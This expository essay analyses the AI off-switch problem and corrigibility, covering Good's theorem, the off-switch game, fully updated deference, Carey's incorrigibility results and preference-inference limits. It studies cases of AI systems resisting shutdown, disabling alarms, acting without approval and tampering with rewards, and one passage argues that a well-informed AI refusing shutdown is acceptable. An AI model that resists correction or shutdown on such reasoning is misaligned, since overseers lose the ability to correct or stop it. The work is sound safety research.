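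Skyrms lists the proof's assumptions in *The Value of Knowledge*. Gathering the evidence must not itself lower the agent's utility, and it must leave the options and their outcomes unchanged. Skyrms illustrates a violation with an Abbott and Costello film in which Costello has to keep a match dry and checks that it is dry by lighting it. The agent must also be certain that it will conditionalize, which means replacing each probability with its old probability conditional on what it has learned, and that it will then choose the best option. For example, someone who expects a parasite to make them believe the opposite of whatever they observe has no reason to gather evidence.

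The theorem also fails in evidential decision theory, where an agent values an option partly by what choosing it would be evidence for. In Newcomb's problem, an opaque box holds a million dollars only if a fairly reliable predictor expected the agent to take that box alone and leave a visible $1,000. An evidential agent refuses a free look inside the box because it expects to take both boxes after looking, and treats that as evidence that the opaque one is empty.

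### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues apply this reasoning to off switches. In their off-switch game, a robot R is considering an action a that is worth U_a to a human H. The human knows U_a, while the robot has only a probability distribution over it and tries to maximize the human's utility. The robot moves first and can act without consulting the human (a), propose the action and wait (w(a)), or switch itself off (s). If it waits, the human either switches it off, for a utility of 0, or lets it go ahead.

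| Robot's move | Payoff if the human would switch it off | Payoff if the human would let it act |
|---|---|---|
| Act at once, a | U_a | U_a |
| Propose and wait, w(a) | 0 | U_a |
| Switch itself off, s | 0 | 0 |

Let Δ be the expected utility of waiting minus that of the better of the other two moves. Theorem 1 assumes that the human is rational and lets the action go ahead exactly when U_a is at least 0. Δ is then never negative, so the robot never does better by disabling its switch. If the robot thinks U_a could be either positive or negative, Δ is positive and waiting is better than both other moves.

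The proof compares waiting with each alternative. Waiting and acting at once give the same result unless the action is harmful, and in that case waiting avoids the harm. Waiting and switching itself off give the same result unless the action is beneficial, and in that case waiting gets the benefit. Hence

$$\Delta=\min\{E[U_a\mid U_a>0]\Pr(U_a>0),\;E[-U_a\mid U_a<0]\Pr(U_a<0)\}$$

In the laboratory, the action is the power cut, worth 20 with probability 0.8 and −30 with probability 0.2. Waiting for approval has an expected utility of 0.8 × 20 + 0.2 × 0 = 16, acting at once has 10, and switching off has 0. Δ is therefore 6, which is the 0.2 chance of avoiding a loss of 30. (Asking the manager was worth 17 rather than 16 because the assistant could go on to schedule after hearing that the samples matter. In the off-switch game, a refusal leaves it with nothing.)

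This removes the assistant's reason to disable the night staff's alarm, as long as the staff stop a power cut only when the samples matter. Disabling the alarm then lowers expected utility from 16 to 10, even if doing so takes no effort or resources.

An uncertain agent gains by waiting only if the human's choice depends on U_a. If somebody presses the switch at random with a fixed probability, waiting yields a mixture of U_a and 0, which can't beat the better of the two. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare their result with earlier work by Soares and colleagues, who tried to adjust a utility function so that an agent would accept shutdown. At best, that agent was indifferent between disabling its switch and switching itself off, whereas an uncertain agent in the off-switch game prefers to leave the switch working.

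Neth's *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (2025) takes up a simple example from Russell's 2019 book. Rob, a software assistant, is considering booking an expensive hotel for Alice and believes the booking's value to her is equally likely to be anywhere from −40 to 60. Booking at once has an expected utility of 10. Rob can also defer, which means proposing the hotel and letting Alice approve or stop the booking. She will approve with probability 0.6, and the average value of a hotel she approves is 30, so deferring has an expected utility of 0.6 × 30 = 18.

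### People who make mistakes

Because people sometimes press the wrong button, a robot that is already certain of U_a has no reason to wait for a human's decision, since the human can only add errors. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of an autonomous car driving an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. The car knows well what it should do and the toddler doesn't, so it would be irresponsible to show the toddler an off switch.

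To study less extreme cases, they consider a human who makes mistakes mostly when little is at stake. This human lets the action go ahead with probability

$$\pi(U_a)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-U_a/\beta}}$$

The number β measures how error-prone the human is. Near β = 0 the human is almost always right, and as β grows the decision approaches a coin toss. If the robot's beliefs about U_a follow a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², the advantage of waiting is

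$$\Delta=\sigma^2\,E[\pi']-|\mu|\Pr(C)$$

Here σ² measures how unsure the robot is about the action's value. The slope of π, written π′, is how much the probability of approval rises with each extra point of value, and E[π′] is the average of that slope over the robot's beliefs. |μ| is the size of the robot's best estimate, ignoring its sign. C is the event that the human overrides what the robot would have done by itself, which means switching the robot off if μ is positive and letting it act if μ is negative.

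The formula follows from an identity for normal distributions, E[X f(X)] = E[X] E[f(X)] + σ² E[f′(X)]. If μ is positive, the robot's alternative to waiting is to act, so Δ = E[U_a π] − μ. Applying the identity turns this into σ² E[π′] − μ(1 − E[π]), where 1 − E[π] is the probability that the human switches the robot off. The term |μ| Pr(C) is what the expected loss from overrides would be if they were unrelated to the action's value, and σ² E[π′] is the benefit from their being related to it.

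Suppose an action's value is normally distributed, with the same mean (10) and standard deviation (20) as the power cut's. With staff who never make mistakes, the benefit is 7.0 and the loss is 3.1, so Δ is about 4.0. At β = 10, the staff would approve 88% of actions worth 20 and 5% of actions worth −30, and Δ falls to about 2.1. At β = 40, they would approve 62% and 32%, and Δ is about −2.1, so the assistant would act without waiting.

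In *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) reach similar conclusions with a robot that has to learn the human's utilities from stated preferences. If the human sometimes makes mistakes, the robot defers only if it represents its own uncertainty. In 1,000 simulations with 30 noisy preferences each, a robot that kept only its best estimate of the utility function never deferred, while robots using three approximations to the full range of possibilities sometimes did. When sending messages carries a penalty, a robot that is certain of the human's utilities never defers, even to a perfectly rational human.

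Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, consider a person who cannot compare two options but has to pick one. The person may pick differently on different occasions, and a robot that assumes complete preferences will mistake this for error. The robot then has less reason to defer to the person, even though the person has made no mistake.

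### The cost of too much uncertainty

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show why designers should not make machines as unsure as possible, even though Δ grows with σ. They imagine a designer whose robot will serve many customers, each of whom places a different value on the action and gives the robot a noisy estimate of that value. Programming the robot to treat these estimates as noisier than they are would strengthen its incentive to wait, but it would also make the robot discount useful information about what the customer wants.

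In the simulations, the average value to customers is highest when the robot is as uncertain as correct Bayesian updating would leave it. A robot that is less uncertain than this is hard to correct, and extra uncertainty increases Δ but makes the robot less useful. That loss grows when the robot has more actions to choose from, since waiting for approval does little good if the robot proposes the wrong action.

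A designer can't make a robot defer reliably just by making it more uncertain about people's preferences. The right amount of uncertainty depends on how much the robot can infer about those preferences from its evidence, and a robot that calculates this correctly may still be quite confident.

### Agents that refuse free information

Neth accepts Theorem 1 but thinks its assumptions are too strong to support a guarantee about real machines. One assumption is that the robot maximizes expected utility. Designers might prefer an agent that gives extra weight to bad outcomes, and Neth points out that such an agent can refuse free information.

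The philosopher Lara Buchak's risk-weighted utility theory describes one such agent. It starts with the value of an option's worst outcome and adds each improvement on it, multiplied by r(x), where x is the probability of getting at least that improvement. With r(x) = x the result is ordinary expected utility. With r(x) = x² the agent discounts improvements that are less than certain. Campbell-Moore and Salow (2019), in *Avoiding Risk and Avoiding Evidence*, use this second rule in an example with a lottery of 100 tickets:

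| Option | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | $1,000 | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Risky | $0 | $2,000 | $1,000 |

If utility equals money, the safe option is worth 1,000 to this agent. The risky one is worth 0.99² × 1,000 + 0.10² × 1,000, or about 990, so the agent prefers the safe one. Now suppose it could first find out for free whether its ticket is among the first eleven. If it is, the risky option becomes worth (10/11)² × 2,000, or about 1,653, and the agent will take it. If it isn't, both options pay $1,000. Finding out first therefore has the same results as choosing the risky option now, and the agent would rather not know because it values the risky option less than the safe one.

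Campbell-Moore and Salow also report Peter Wakker's more general result that Good's guarantee fails for every theory that allows violations of the sure-thing principle. That principle requires an agent choosing between two options to ignore the outcomes they have in common. The result assumes that the agent predicts its later choices and plans around them. An agent that could commit itself to a plan would have no reason to avoid the evidence.

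Agents with imprecise probabilities, which use a range of probabilities when they lack the evidence for a single one, can also refuse free information. Neth thinks designers might reasonably want both these agents and risk-sensitive ones, since many people are sensitive to risk and there is often no good basis for a precise probability. A precise probability seems particularly hard to justify when it is about what people want.

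However, this objection has little force in the original off-switch game. With a perfectly rational human, waiting yields at least as much utility as acting or switching off, whatever the value of U_a. Any agent that prefers options that can't turn out worse will therefore wait, including a risk-weighted one. A risk-weighted agent may refuse if the evidence can mislead, because it gives that danger extra weight, but it may still accept. In the laboratory, for example, an assistant using r(x) = x² would value scheduling at about 5.6 and asking an honest manager at 14.6, so it would ask.

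Good's theorem also requires the agent to be certain that it will update by conditionalization. Neth stresses in *Rational Aversion to Information* that updating correctly without this certainty isn't enough. Neth doubts that an advanced machine should be certain of this, because it is a physical system that could malfunction. Exact updating is also computationally intractable in general, so a machine would probably have to approximate it. If the agent assigns any positive probability to updating wrongly, there is some choice in which it maximizes expected utility by refusing free information.

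The size of that probability still matters. Suppose the laboratory's assistant assigns probability δ to taking the manager's answer the wrong way round. Asking then has an expected utility of 17 − 18.2δ, so the assistant asks unless δ is above about 0.38. Neth's point refutes the claim that every expected utility maximizer always prefers to learn, but in this case the assistant would decline to ask only if it thought itself very unreliable.

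### Misleading answers

Neth's most damaging example needs only a small chance that Alice answers wrongly. Suppose Rob now believes the hotel's value to Alice is equally likely to be anywhere from −10 to 90. Booking at once has an expected utility of 40. If Alice's answer always matches her preferences, deferring has an expected utility of 0.9 × 45 = 40.5, so Rob should still defer, but only by a margin of 0.5.

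Now let ε be the probability that her answer is misleading. She may reject a hotel she would like or approve one she wouldn't, perhaps because of a bad connection or because she is deceiving herself. If she would like the hotel, it is worth 45 on average, and if she wouldn't, it is worth −5. The expected utility of deferring is therefore

$$0.9(1-\varepsilon)\times 45+0.1\,\varepsilon\times(-5)=40.5-41\varepsilon$$

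This is below 40 when ε is above about 1.2%, and Rob then books the hotel without asking. For any error rate above zero, Neth can construct a similar case by making Rob more confident.

The laboratory's assistant tolerates mistakes much better than Rob does. If the staff wrongly approve or reject a power cut with probability ε, waiting for their decision has an expected utility of 16 − 22ε, and the assistant waits unless ε is above about 27%. Deferring to perfect staff would gain it 6 points, while deferring to a perfect Alice would gain Rob only half a point. A small error rate therefore stops an agent from deferring only when the agent expects to gain little by it. But an agent that is wrongly confident in its action also expects to gain little, so a small error rate can stop it from deferring even when the action would be a disaster.

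One reply is that Rob is right not to ask, since its evidence already strongly favors the hotel. Neth agrees that this can be reasonable if Rob's prior is reasonable. But Russell's proposal was meant to help designers who don't know how to write down the correct reward function, and writing down the correct prior may be just as hard. In a higher-stakes version, the machine is considering a climate intervention that would permanently turn the sky orange. If it is confident enough that people will accept this, and expects them to answer wrongly now and then, it could go ahead without asking.

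This example also shows that deferring differs from learning. At ε = 2%, deferring has an expected utility of about 39.7, so Rob would rather book at once. But Rob has no objection to hearing Alice's answer, as long as it remains free to ignore her. After a "no", Rob would put the probability that she dislikes the hotel at about 84%, but it would still book, because the expected value of booking would be about 2.8. Good's theorem covers hearing the answer and then choosing freely, but a human with an off switch needs a machine that stops when told to.

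### Other sources of information

Good's theorem gives an agent a reason to get information, but not necessarily from the person at the switch. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge this as an important limitation of their game, in which the human's decision is the only source of information. If a robot had another source, it might disable its off switch, learn what it needs and then decide for itself. *The Veto Variable* concludes that deference depends on what other information the agent can get, as well as on how well calibrated its uncertainty is.

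In the laboratory, suppose the assistant could find out for certain whether the samples matter by reading the freezer inventory. Reading it and then choosing freely has an expected utility of 17. If the assistant reads the inventory but leaves the alarm on, and the staff wrongly stop 5% of good power cuts, its expected utility falls to 16.2, so it gains 0.8 by disabling the alarm. Either option is better than proposing the power cut and relying on staff who are wrong 5% of the time in either direction, which has an expected utility of 14.9. The staff's decisions were valuable to the assistant only while they could give it information it couldn't get more reliably elsewhere.

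### What the human cannot see

In the original game, the human knows everything the robot knows and also knows U_a, but powerful machines may have information that people lack. In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, Garber, Subramani and colleagues let each player see only part of the situation. They find that an assistant can do best by sometimes avoiding shutdown, even if the human is perfectly rational and both want the same thing.

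In their main example, a person wants an assistant to delete some files. The person's computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of an operating system, with equal probability, and only the person knows which. The assistant writes code that is equally likely to suit the old version or the new one, and only the assistant knows which. The shared payoffs from running the code are:

| | Legacy code | Modern code |
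|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | 3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | 5 |

Not running the code is worth 0. If the assistant always waits for approval, the person can't tell which type of code it has written. The person does best to approve on version 2.0, where the average payoff is 2, and to refuse on version 1.0, where it is −1, so the expected payoff is 1. The pair do better if the assistant runs legacy code at once and waits only when it has written modern code. They then get 3 or −1 from legacy code. When the assistant waits, the person knows the code is modern, and approves on version 2.0 for 5 and refuses on version 1.0 for 0. The expected payoff rises to (3 − 1 + 5 + 0)/4 = 1.75, the best the two can do.

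The assistant skips approval for legacy code because a mistake there would do little harm and a success would do more good. Garber and colleagues prove that always waiting is optimal if the assistant has no useful information that the human lacks. Never waiting is optimal if the human has no useful information that the assistant lacks. The original off-switch game is an example of the first case, so its robot always defers.

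Between these extremes, giving the human more information can reduce deference. Garber and colleagues add a version 1.1 to the example, so that there are three equally likely versions, and two new types of code:

| | Code A | Code B |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | 1 | −5 |
| Version 1.1 | −2 | 3 |
| Version 2.0 | 3 | 3 |

If the person sees only the first digit of the version number, the assistant does best by always waiting, and the expected payoff is 1. If the person sees the full number, the best plan is for the assistant to run code A immediately and wait only with code B, and the expected payoff rises to 4/3. The person can then tell from the wait that the assistant has written code B. A person on version 1.1, who should approve code B but not code A, can therefore approve whenever the assistant waits.

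Letting the assistant send messages doesn't reliably fix this. If it can report everything it has seen, there is an optimal plan in which it always defers. But if it can send only a limited number of different messages, allowing more can make it defer less. Garber and colleagues also find that giving the human more information can reduce deference even when the human ignores what the assistant's waiting might reveal, so the effect doesn't depend entirely on the two cooperating through signals.

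By the game's standard, none of this is misbehavior, because the assistant avoids shutdown only where doing so raises the payoff it shares with the human. Garber and colleagues reply that a payoff function may leave out some of what people care about, so a plan that maximizes it may still be bad for those people. The objection that stated objectives are usually wrong therefore still applies, because the designer of an assistance game has to specify what the shared payoff could be. Garber and colleagues don't know how often situations like their examples arise in practice.

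### Deference without maximization

In all of these models, a machine defers when deferring has the highest expected utility. This rule makes a machine leave its off switch alone when it is uncertain about its objective, though it would disable the switch if its objective were fixed. A designer who makes the machine maximize less strictly to make it safer may therefore also weaken its reason to ask.

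Suppose that the laboratory's assistant accepts any option with an expected utility of at least 10. Cutting the power without asking meets that threshold exactly. Asking has an expected utility of 16, even after subtracting 1 point for asking, but the rule gives the assistant no reason to prefer it. An assistant that follows maximin, choosing the option whose worst case is best, wouldn't ask, because the worst result after asking is 5 − 1 = 4, while scheduling immediately guarantees at least 5. Scheduling is safe for the samples, but when the samples don't matter, the laboratory gives up the 20 points it could have had.

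Making a machine maximize less strongly can also reduce its incentive to disable its alarm, so the change isn't necessarily for the worse. But the designer can no longer rely on the value of information to make the machine ask, and would have to add a separate requirement that it wait for approval.

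## When the prior is wrong or the learning is over

An uncertain agent asks because the answer might change its decision, so its reason to ask weakens as it learns. Suppose the laboratory's assistant, after watching the staff, assigns probability 0.99 to the hypothesis that only the bill matters. Cutting the power at once has an expected utility of 0.99 × 20 + 0.01 × (−30) = 19.5. Asking the manager first has an expected utility of 0.99 × 20 + 0.01 × 5 − 1 = 18.85, where the 1 point subtracted is the loss from asking. The assistant therefore cuts the power without asking.

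The assistant stops asking after a single evening on which the technician doesn't check the freezers, because asking then gains slightly less than the 1 point it loses.

If 0.99 is the right probability, cutting the power without asking is sensible. But if the evidence supports only 0.8, cutting the power is worth 10 points and asking is worth 16, so the assistant's overconfidence loses the laboratory 6 points.

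### Fully updated deference

Arbital's online encyclopedia article *Problem of fully updated deference* goes further, arguing that an agent capable enough to foresee the end of its learning may stop deferring long before that point. The argument is about whether uncertainty can make a machine corrigible, meaning that it lets people correct it or shut it down.

Arbital's example is an AI that gives three utility functions a probability of 1/3 each and believes that people know which is correct. It starts optimizing the first, sees its programmers heading for the off switch, and concludes that the first was wrong. The other two now have a probability of 1/2 each. The AI could gamble on one of them, aim for the best compromise, or shut down and leave people to pursue what they want. It prefers shutting down to the compromise if

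$$\tfrac12 U_2(c)+\tfrac12 U_3(c)<\tfrac12 U_2(v_2)+\tfrac12 U_3(v_3)$$

Here c is the best compromise outcome the AI can reach, and v₂ and v₃ are what people would achieve by themselves if U₂ or U₃ were correct. Shutting down can be the best choice even if people are less capable than the AI. Suppose the AI would score 100 if it knew the right function, people would score 60, and the compromise scores 40 under either function. Shutting down then beats the compromise by 20 points, and it also beats a gamble on one function if optimizing the wrong one scores 0.

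So far this repeats the off-switch argument. But the AI could also prevent the shutdown, study people until it knows which function is correct, and then optimize that function, for a score close to 100. Shutting down looked attractive because people's behavior depends on the correct function, but that dependence also lets the AI learn the function by watching them.

This can affect what the AI does before it finishes learning. If it expects to know enough later to act alone, it has a reason to protect its later self now. The laboratory's assistant, which did better by reading the freezer inventory with the alarm disabled, could just as well disable the alarm first, while it still thinks there is a 0.2 probability that the samples matter, and read the inventory afterwards.

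Some uncertainty may never go away, and by the averaging result the AI then acts on the average of the remaining candidate utility functions. Arbital uses T for this average once the AI has learned all it can. An AI that can predict it will end up with T will treat its off switch much as if T had always been its fixed objective. If T is far from what people want, the AI has reason to resist shutdown. It also has reason to resist programmers who try to replace its prior with one that leads to a different utility function.

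How long an agent keeps learning therefore matters more than how unsure it is. *Utility uncertainty vs. expected information gain* (michaelcohen, 2023) measures expected learning by how poorly an agent expects its current beliefs to approximate its later ones. For a Bayesian agent following its own plan, this quantity goes to zero over time, and so does the caution it produced.

### Attempts to keep the agent deferring

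A designer might try to make the AI believe that it can't learn the correct function by observation. Arbital replies that the AI would then also see no information in people reaching for the switch, so it would have no reason to let them use it. The designer instead needs an AI that expects its own reasoning to go wrong even after it has taken people's objections into account. Ordinary agents don't reason this way, because they trust their beliefs once they have updated on new evidence.

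Arbital compares what is needed to Death in Damascus, a puzzle in which Death, an excellent predictor, has told you that you will die in whichever of two cities you choose. Decision theorists disagree about how to reason in this case, and it's unclear whether any of their answers would help with off switches.

Russell doesn't accept the argument. *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) reports a short exchange between him and Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Russell applies the off-switch analysis to "do nothing and keep observing" as he would to any other action. The AI might be using scarce resources or blocking a railway line while it observes, so unless it is certain that people would allow this, it does best to propose observing and wait. If observing is guaranteed to be harmless, Russell sees no problem with it.

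That seems right for a machine that only watches. But the AI in Arbital's example prevents its shutdown so that it can act alone afterwards, and people would want to stop that later action. Russell's reply also assumes that people's decisions are reliable enough to be worth waiting for, but Alice's sometimes weren't in the hotel example.

Another reply is that Arbital undervalues shutdown. People who switch off a faulty AI will probably repair and restart it, so the alternative to the AI's own plan is what the repaired version would do, not unaided human effort. If the repaired version would score 98 in the example above, the AI gives up only about 2 points by accepting shutdown, and the risks of resisting might easily outweigh that. This makes deference more likely, but it still depends on how the AI rates the repaired version, and an AI that expects to reach the right answer by updating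 will see little need for repair.

A more basic reply is that the AI's refusal to shut down is not a problem. If the prior includes the true utility function and the AI interprets its evidence correctly, it will refuse only when it expects to serve people's real preferences better by continuing. A capable AI with accurate beliefs will usually be right about this. When a refusal does harm, the cause is a bad prior or false beliefs, which would be a problem for nearly any design.

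The AI researcher Rohin Shah takes a similar view in a comment on *Utility uncertainty vs. expected information gain*. Shah doesn't find fully updated deference very compelling, but distrusts utility uncertainty in a superintelligent system for two other reasons. It seems hard to write down a distribution guaranteed to include the truth. It also seems hard to interpret observations correctly, because the probability of an observation under a given utility function is not a fact about the world that anyone could look up. If those problems were solved, Shah would be content with an AI that prevented people from shutting it down, and describes such a system as aligned but not corrigible.

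This reply is sound as far as it goes, but it gives up the hope many people had for Russell's proposal, that uncertainty would keep a machine correctable even if its designers got value learning wrong. If the machine stays safe only when value learning goes right, the off switch no longer guards against value learning going wrong. A defender can still hope that learning won't end for a long time, and that researchers will improve the priors quickly enough to stay ahead of the machines that use them. That hope is reasonable for machines with limited foresight, but weaker for machines that can predict where their own learning will end.

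### Hypotheses with a prior of zero

Bayes' rule multiplies each hypothesis's prior probability by how well the hypothesis predicts the evidence. A hypothesis with a prior probability of zero therefore stays at zero, whatever the evidence.

Suppose that cutting the laboratory's power would also stop the ventilation in a chemical store, so that the power cut is really worth −100. The designer didn't think of this, and the assistant's prior covers only the original two columns. The assistant reads the inventory, finds that the freezers are empty, and becomes certain that only the bill matters. It now has only one hypothesis left, so if the staff protest against the power cut, it has to attribute their protests to human error, however many there are.

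Even a very small prior on the ventilation hypothesis would have prevented this. Suppose the prior is 0.001, and each member of staff independently protests with probability 0.9 if the hypothesis is true and 0.05 if it is false. One protest raises the hypothesis's probability to about 0.018, and the assistant still prefers to cut the power. After two protests the probability is about 0.24 and cutting the power has an expected utility of about −9, so the assistant schedules the heating instead.

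In the 2022 exchange, Russell objected that the catastrophes in Yudkowsky's argument require this kind of defective prior. In the post's example, an AI asks people their favorite color and then fills the universe with paperclips of that color. Russell said this could happen only if somebody had assigned zero probability to every hypothesis on which people don't want a universe of paperclips. He added that if the prior excludes the true utility function but includes one that differs from it by 0.1%, people would still get at least 99.9% of the possible utility, probably far more than they could achieve by themselves.

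Whether Russell's conclusion follows depends on how one measures the 0.1% difference. If "0.1% different" means that optimizing the wrong function loses 0.1% of the true utility, the conclusion follows immediately. If it means that the two functions nearly agree across most outcomes, the conclusion doesn't follow, because a function can agree almost everywhere and still give its highest score to a disaster, as in the railway example from Cross and colleagues. Yudkowsky replied that once the AI stops looking for evidence, any learning rule people can now state will have an average far from human values. He didn't prove this, and Russell's side hasn't produced a prior that clearly avoids this problem. According to the post, the two men disagree about whether an AI could end up with an uncorrectably wrong model of what people want.

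According to the review *Thoughts on “Human-Compatible”*, Russell's book proposes to avoid such priors by ensuring that the machine's hypotheses include the true preferences, and by letting the machine add features it didn't previously know about. The review notes that the book doesn't explain how the machine would add them.

### Obedience when features are missing

An omitted hypothesis does less harm if the machine follows orders that it can't explain. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) studies a robot that receives an order at every step and decides whether to carry it out. An action's reward is the sum of its features weighted by parameters θ, which the human knows and the robot infers from the orders. The human sometimes gives bad orders, but better ones are more likely. Milli and colleagues measure the robot's obedience, which is the probability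 that it follows an order, and its autonomy advantage, which is the extra reward it expects compared with a robot that follows every order.

If the robot's model is correct, some disobedience is useful. The optimal robot acts on its average estimate of θ and, on average, does at least as well as a blindly obedient one. It obeys every order only if the human is perfectly rational. As it learns, it comes to follow an order only when that order is the best available action. People who make more mistakes eventually gain more from such a robot, but it learns more slowly from them.

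In simulations with ten possible actions, a robot whose list of features included irrelevant extras was more obedient than it would have been with the correct list, and it still had a positive autonomy advantage. A robot whose list was missing features was less obedient than it should have been, and sometimes did worse than one that simply obeyed.

Suppose that in the laboratory example, the assistant's model has only one feature, money saved. Cutting the power is best if that feature has a positive weight, and doing nothing is best if the weight is negative. Scheduling the heating is never the single best option, so no weight explains an order to schedule it, and an assistant that always does what is best under its estimate won't follow that order. Adding a feature for the samples would allow weights that explain the order.

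Milli and colleagues turn this into a test for a robot that estimates θ by maximum likelihood, which means it ignores the prior and chooses the value under which the orders were most probable. If the size of the weights is limited, such a robot follows its first order whenever some θ makes that order optimal. The robot therefore obeys for a trial period of ten orders and checks how often an estimate based on each order alone would have led it to obey that order. If it would not have obeyed nearly every time, it probably lacks some features, so it continues to obey permanently. This robot did better than one without the test when features were missing and equally well when none were.

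Another advantage of the maximum likelihood robot over the one that is optimal under the model is that its actions don't depend on how error-prone it assumes the human to be. Designers who doubt their model may therefore prefer the cruder method, and Milli and colleagues conclude that robots should err on the side of obedience for now.

### A sign error in the reward function

*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) considers a mistake that more learning can't fix. In Carey's games, θ is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the robot's prior over θ is correct. But there is a 10% chance that its reward function contains a sign error, and the robot doesn't know this is possible. The true value of a risky action is 2 − 52θ, so either 2 or −50, and a safe action is worth 1. A robot with the error calculates the risky action's value as 2 + 52θ, so either 2 or 54. Both exceed the safe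 action's 1, so the robot takes the risky action whatever the human orders and whatever it believes about θ.

In 5% of cases, the robot is faulty and θ is 1. The loss of 50 in those cases lowers the expected value by 2.5. No outcome is worth more than 2, so the expected value is negative whatever the human does.

An off switch doesn't help if the robot decides whether to obey it. Shutting down is worth 0, and the faulty robot expects at least 2 from continuing. The order to shut down may well give it information about θ, but it would continue under either value, so the information can't change its decision.

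Carey then gives the robot a hard-coded shutdown command. The human can now order the safe action first and shutdown next. A working robot earns 1 and a faulty one is shut down and earns 0, so the game's expected value is 0.9. But if the faulty robot can reach the risky action by a route that avoids shutdown, it takes that route, and the expected value is negative again.

Carey tries two changes to the robot's rewards. A large reward for shutting down makes even the working robot shut down, and the game is then worth nothing. The other change, called utility indifference, gives the robot exactly the reward for shutting down that it would have expected from continuing. This works if the robot loses a little by avoiding the switch, but fails if it gains a little, for example because it can reuse the switch's hardware.

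The negative totals depend on the numbers Carey chose. In the game without an off switch, the expected value would be positive if the fault probability were below about 6%. But the faulty robot's indifference to shutdown commands is the more important result, and it doesn't depend on that probability. This result doesn't contradict the off-switch theorems, which assume that the robot's beliefs about the reward are correct.

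*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) presents a more general negative result about agents that maximize expected reward under uncertainty about the state of the world. These agents can shut down and receive a reward of 0 from then on, or tamper with their own reward so that it always exceeds twice the normal maximum. Their proxy reward is also positive in some catastrophic states. Uncertainty about the state gives them no reason to shut down, because tampering yields more reward than shutdown in every state.

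Carey also found an error that Milli and colleagues' trial period would miss. A robot might be unable to distinguish a good action from a bad one and record both under one label. It would predict the human's choices perfectly throughout the trial but perform the bad action every time afterwards, so if the good action was shutting down, it would never shut down.

*AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) describes a debate over whether a robot ignoring shutdown commands is a feature, as Milli and colleagues suggest, or a bug, as Carey suggests. Both want designers to prepare for wrong models, but Carey goes further and wants a small shutdown module, simple enough to verify, that works even if the prior, the reward function or the list of actions contains mistakes. The rest of the system would also need some incentive to keep the module. Carey thinks such systems are feasible but doesn't construct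 one.

### Telling preferences from mistakes

Even with a complete list of hypotheses, an agent needs a correct model of how people behave under each of them. Suppose the laboratory's designer had swapped the technician's two probabilities of checking the freezers, 0.9 and 0.1. The assistant would then take a check as evidence that the samples don't matter, and cut the power. It would still expect a utility of 15.2 from watching the technician, but the laboratory would get about 0.6, compared with 10 if the assistant had ignored the technician. Good's theorem is only about the utility the agent expects, so it doesn't guarantee that observing helps an agent with a false model of the evidence.

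Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that a machine can't learn both a person's objective and the model of their behavior from observations alone, however many it has. They describe a person by a reward function R and a planner p, which turns any reward function into behavior and so contains all the person's rationality and biases. The machine sees only the behavior p(R). For any behavior and any reward function, some planner produces that behavior from that reward function.

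A technician who checks the freezers may want the samples safe and act sensibly. Another would check the freezers no matter what they wanted. A third wants the samples ruined but always does the opposite of what would achieve this. All three behave identically. Watching them in more situations doesn't help a machine tell them apart, because the proof that behavior alone doesn't reveal what a person wants already assumes the machine can predict that behavior perfectly. If the machine can't rule out any reward function, then whatever it does, its shortfall under some reward function is at least half the largest shortfall possible.

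Scientists usually deal with this kind of problem by preferring simple explanations, but Armstrong and Mindermann show that simplicity doesn't help here. They measure an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest program that produces it. Reversing the signs of the reward and the planner turns the sensible technician into the perverse one and adds very little to the program, so the two explanations are about equally simple. The explanation in which the technician would check the freezers regardless is simpler still, because it contains little besides the behavior itself.

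The explanation most people would accept is probably longer. It has to state how strong each human bias is and explain why irrelevant numbers seem to influence what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann present this last step of the argument as a conjecture and give reasons for it. They also admit that a contrived programming language could make any explanation short.

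People do infer each other's preferences, and they often agree about who is being irrational. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude from this that people share "normative assumptions" about which goals are plausible and which choices are reasonable, and that these assumptions don't come from observation alone. A designer could build such assumptions into a machine. *The Veto Variable* therefore treats the premise that human interventions are informative as an engineering commitment rather than something the machine could discover for itself.

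*On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (2022) proves that an arbitrarily small error in the model of human behavior can cause a large error in the inferred reward. It also identifies conditions under which the reward error is at most proportional to the model error. In its experiments, which covered several biases and environments, more accurate models of people consistently led to more accurate inferences, so the worst case may not be typical.

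*Human irrationality* (2021) compares inference that knows which bias a person has with inference that always assumes noisy rationality, meaning that people make random mistakes but usually choose better actions. It finds that wrongly assuming noisy rationality does far more damage than the biases themselves. In one example, a person walks to a nearby reward because they can't see far enough ahead to notice a more distant one. A machine that assumes noisy rationality concludes that the nearby reward can't be much smaller than the distant one.

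A machine can also be wrong about which options people had to choose from. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2021) finds that in the most extreme case, the machine mistakes the best feedback a person could give for the worst, and updates strongly toward the opposite of the true reward. Other errors of this type do less harm, and a designer might deliberately err in their direction.

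### What the designer still has to get right

Russell's proposal answers part of the objection that stated objectives are wrong. The laboratory's designer no longer has to know whether the samples matter, as long as the prior gives some probability to the hypothesis that they do, the staff act differently if it is true, and the assistant knows roughly how. A rule for learning preferences may also be much simpler than a full description of them, as Arbital accepts. Russell compares writing such a rule to writing an algorithm for square roots instead of guessing the root of a trillion-digit number. Yudkowsky agrees that this is progress toward a machine with the right values, but he doesn't think it is progress toward one that people can shut down.

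The comparison is slightly too favorable to the proposal, because nobody can check a learned utility function against behavior the way they can check a square root by squaring it. The behavior fits the opposite function equally well. The designer therefore still has to judge what people value and which of their choices are mistakes, and these judgments go into the prior and the model of human behavior. *The Specification Trap* (2025) makes this point about the prior, where it says the gap between facts and values reappears. It also distinguishes uncertainty about which utility function a person has from uncertainty about whether they have one at all, and an assistance game represents only the first.

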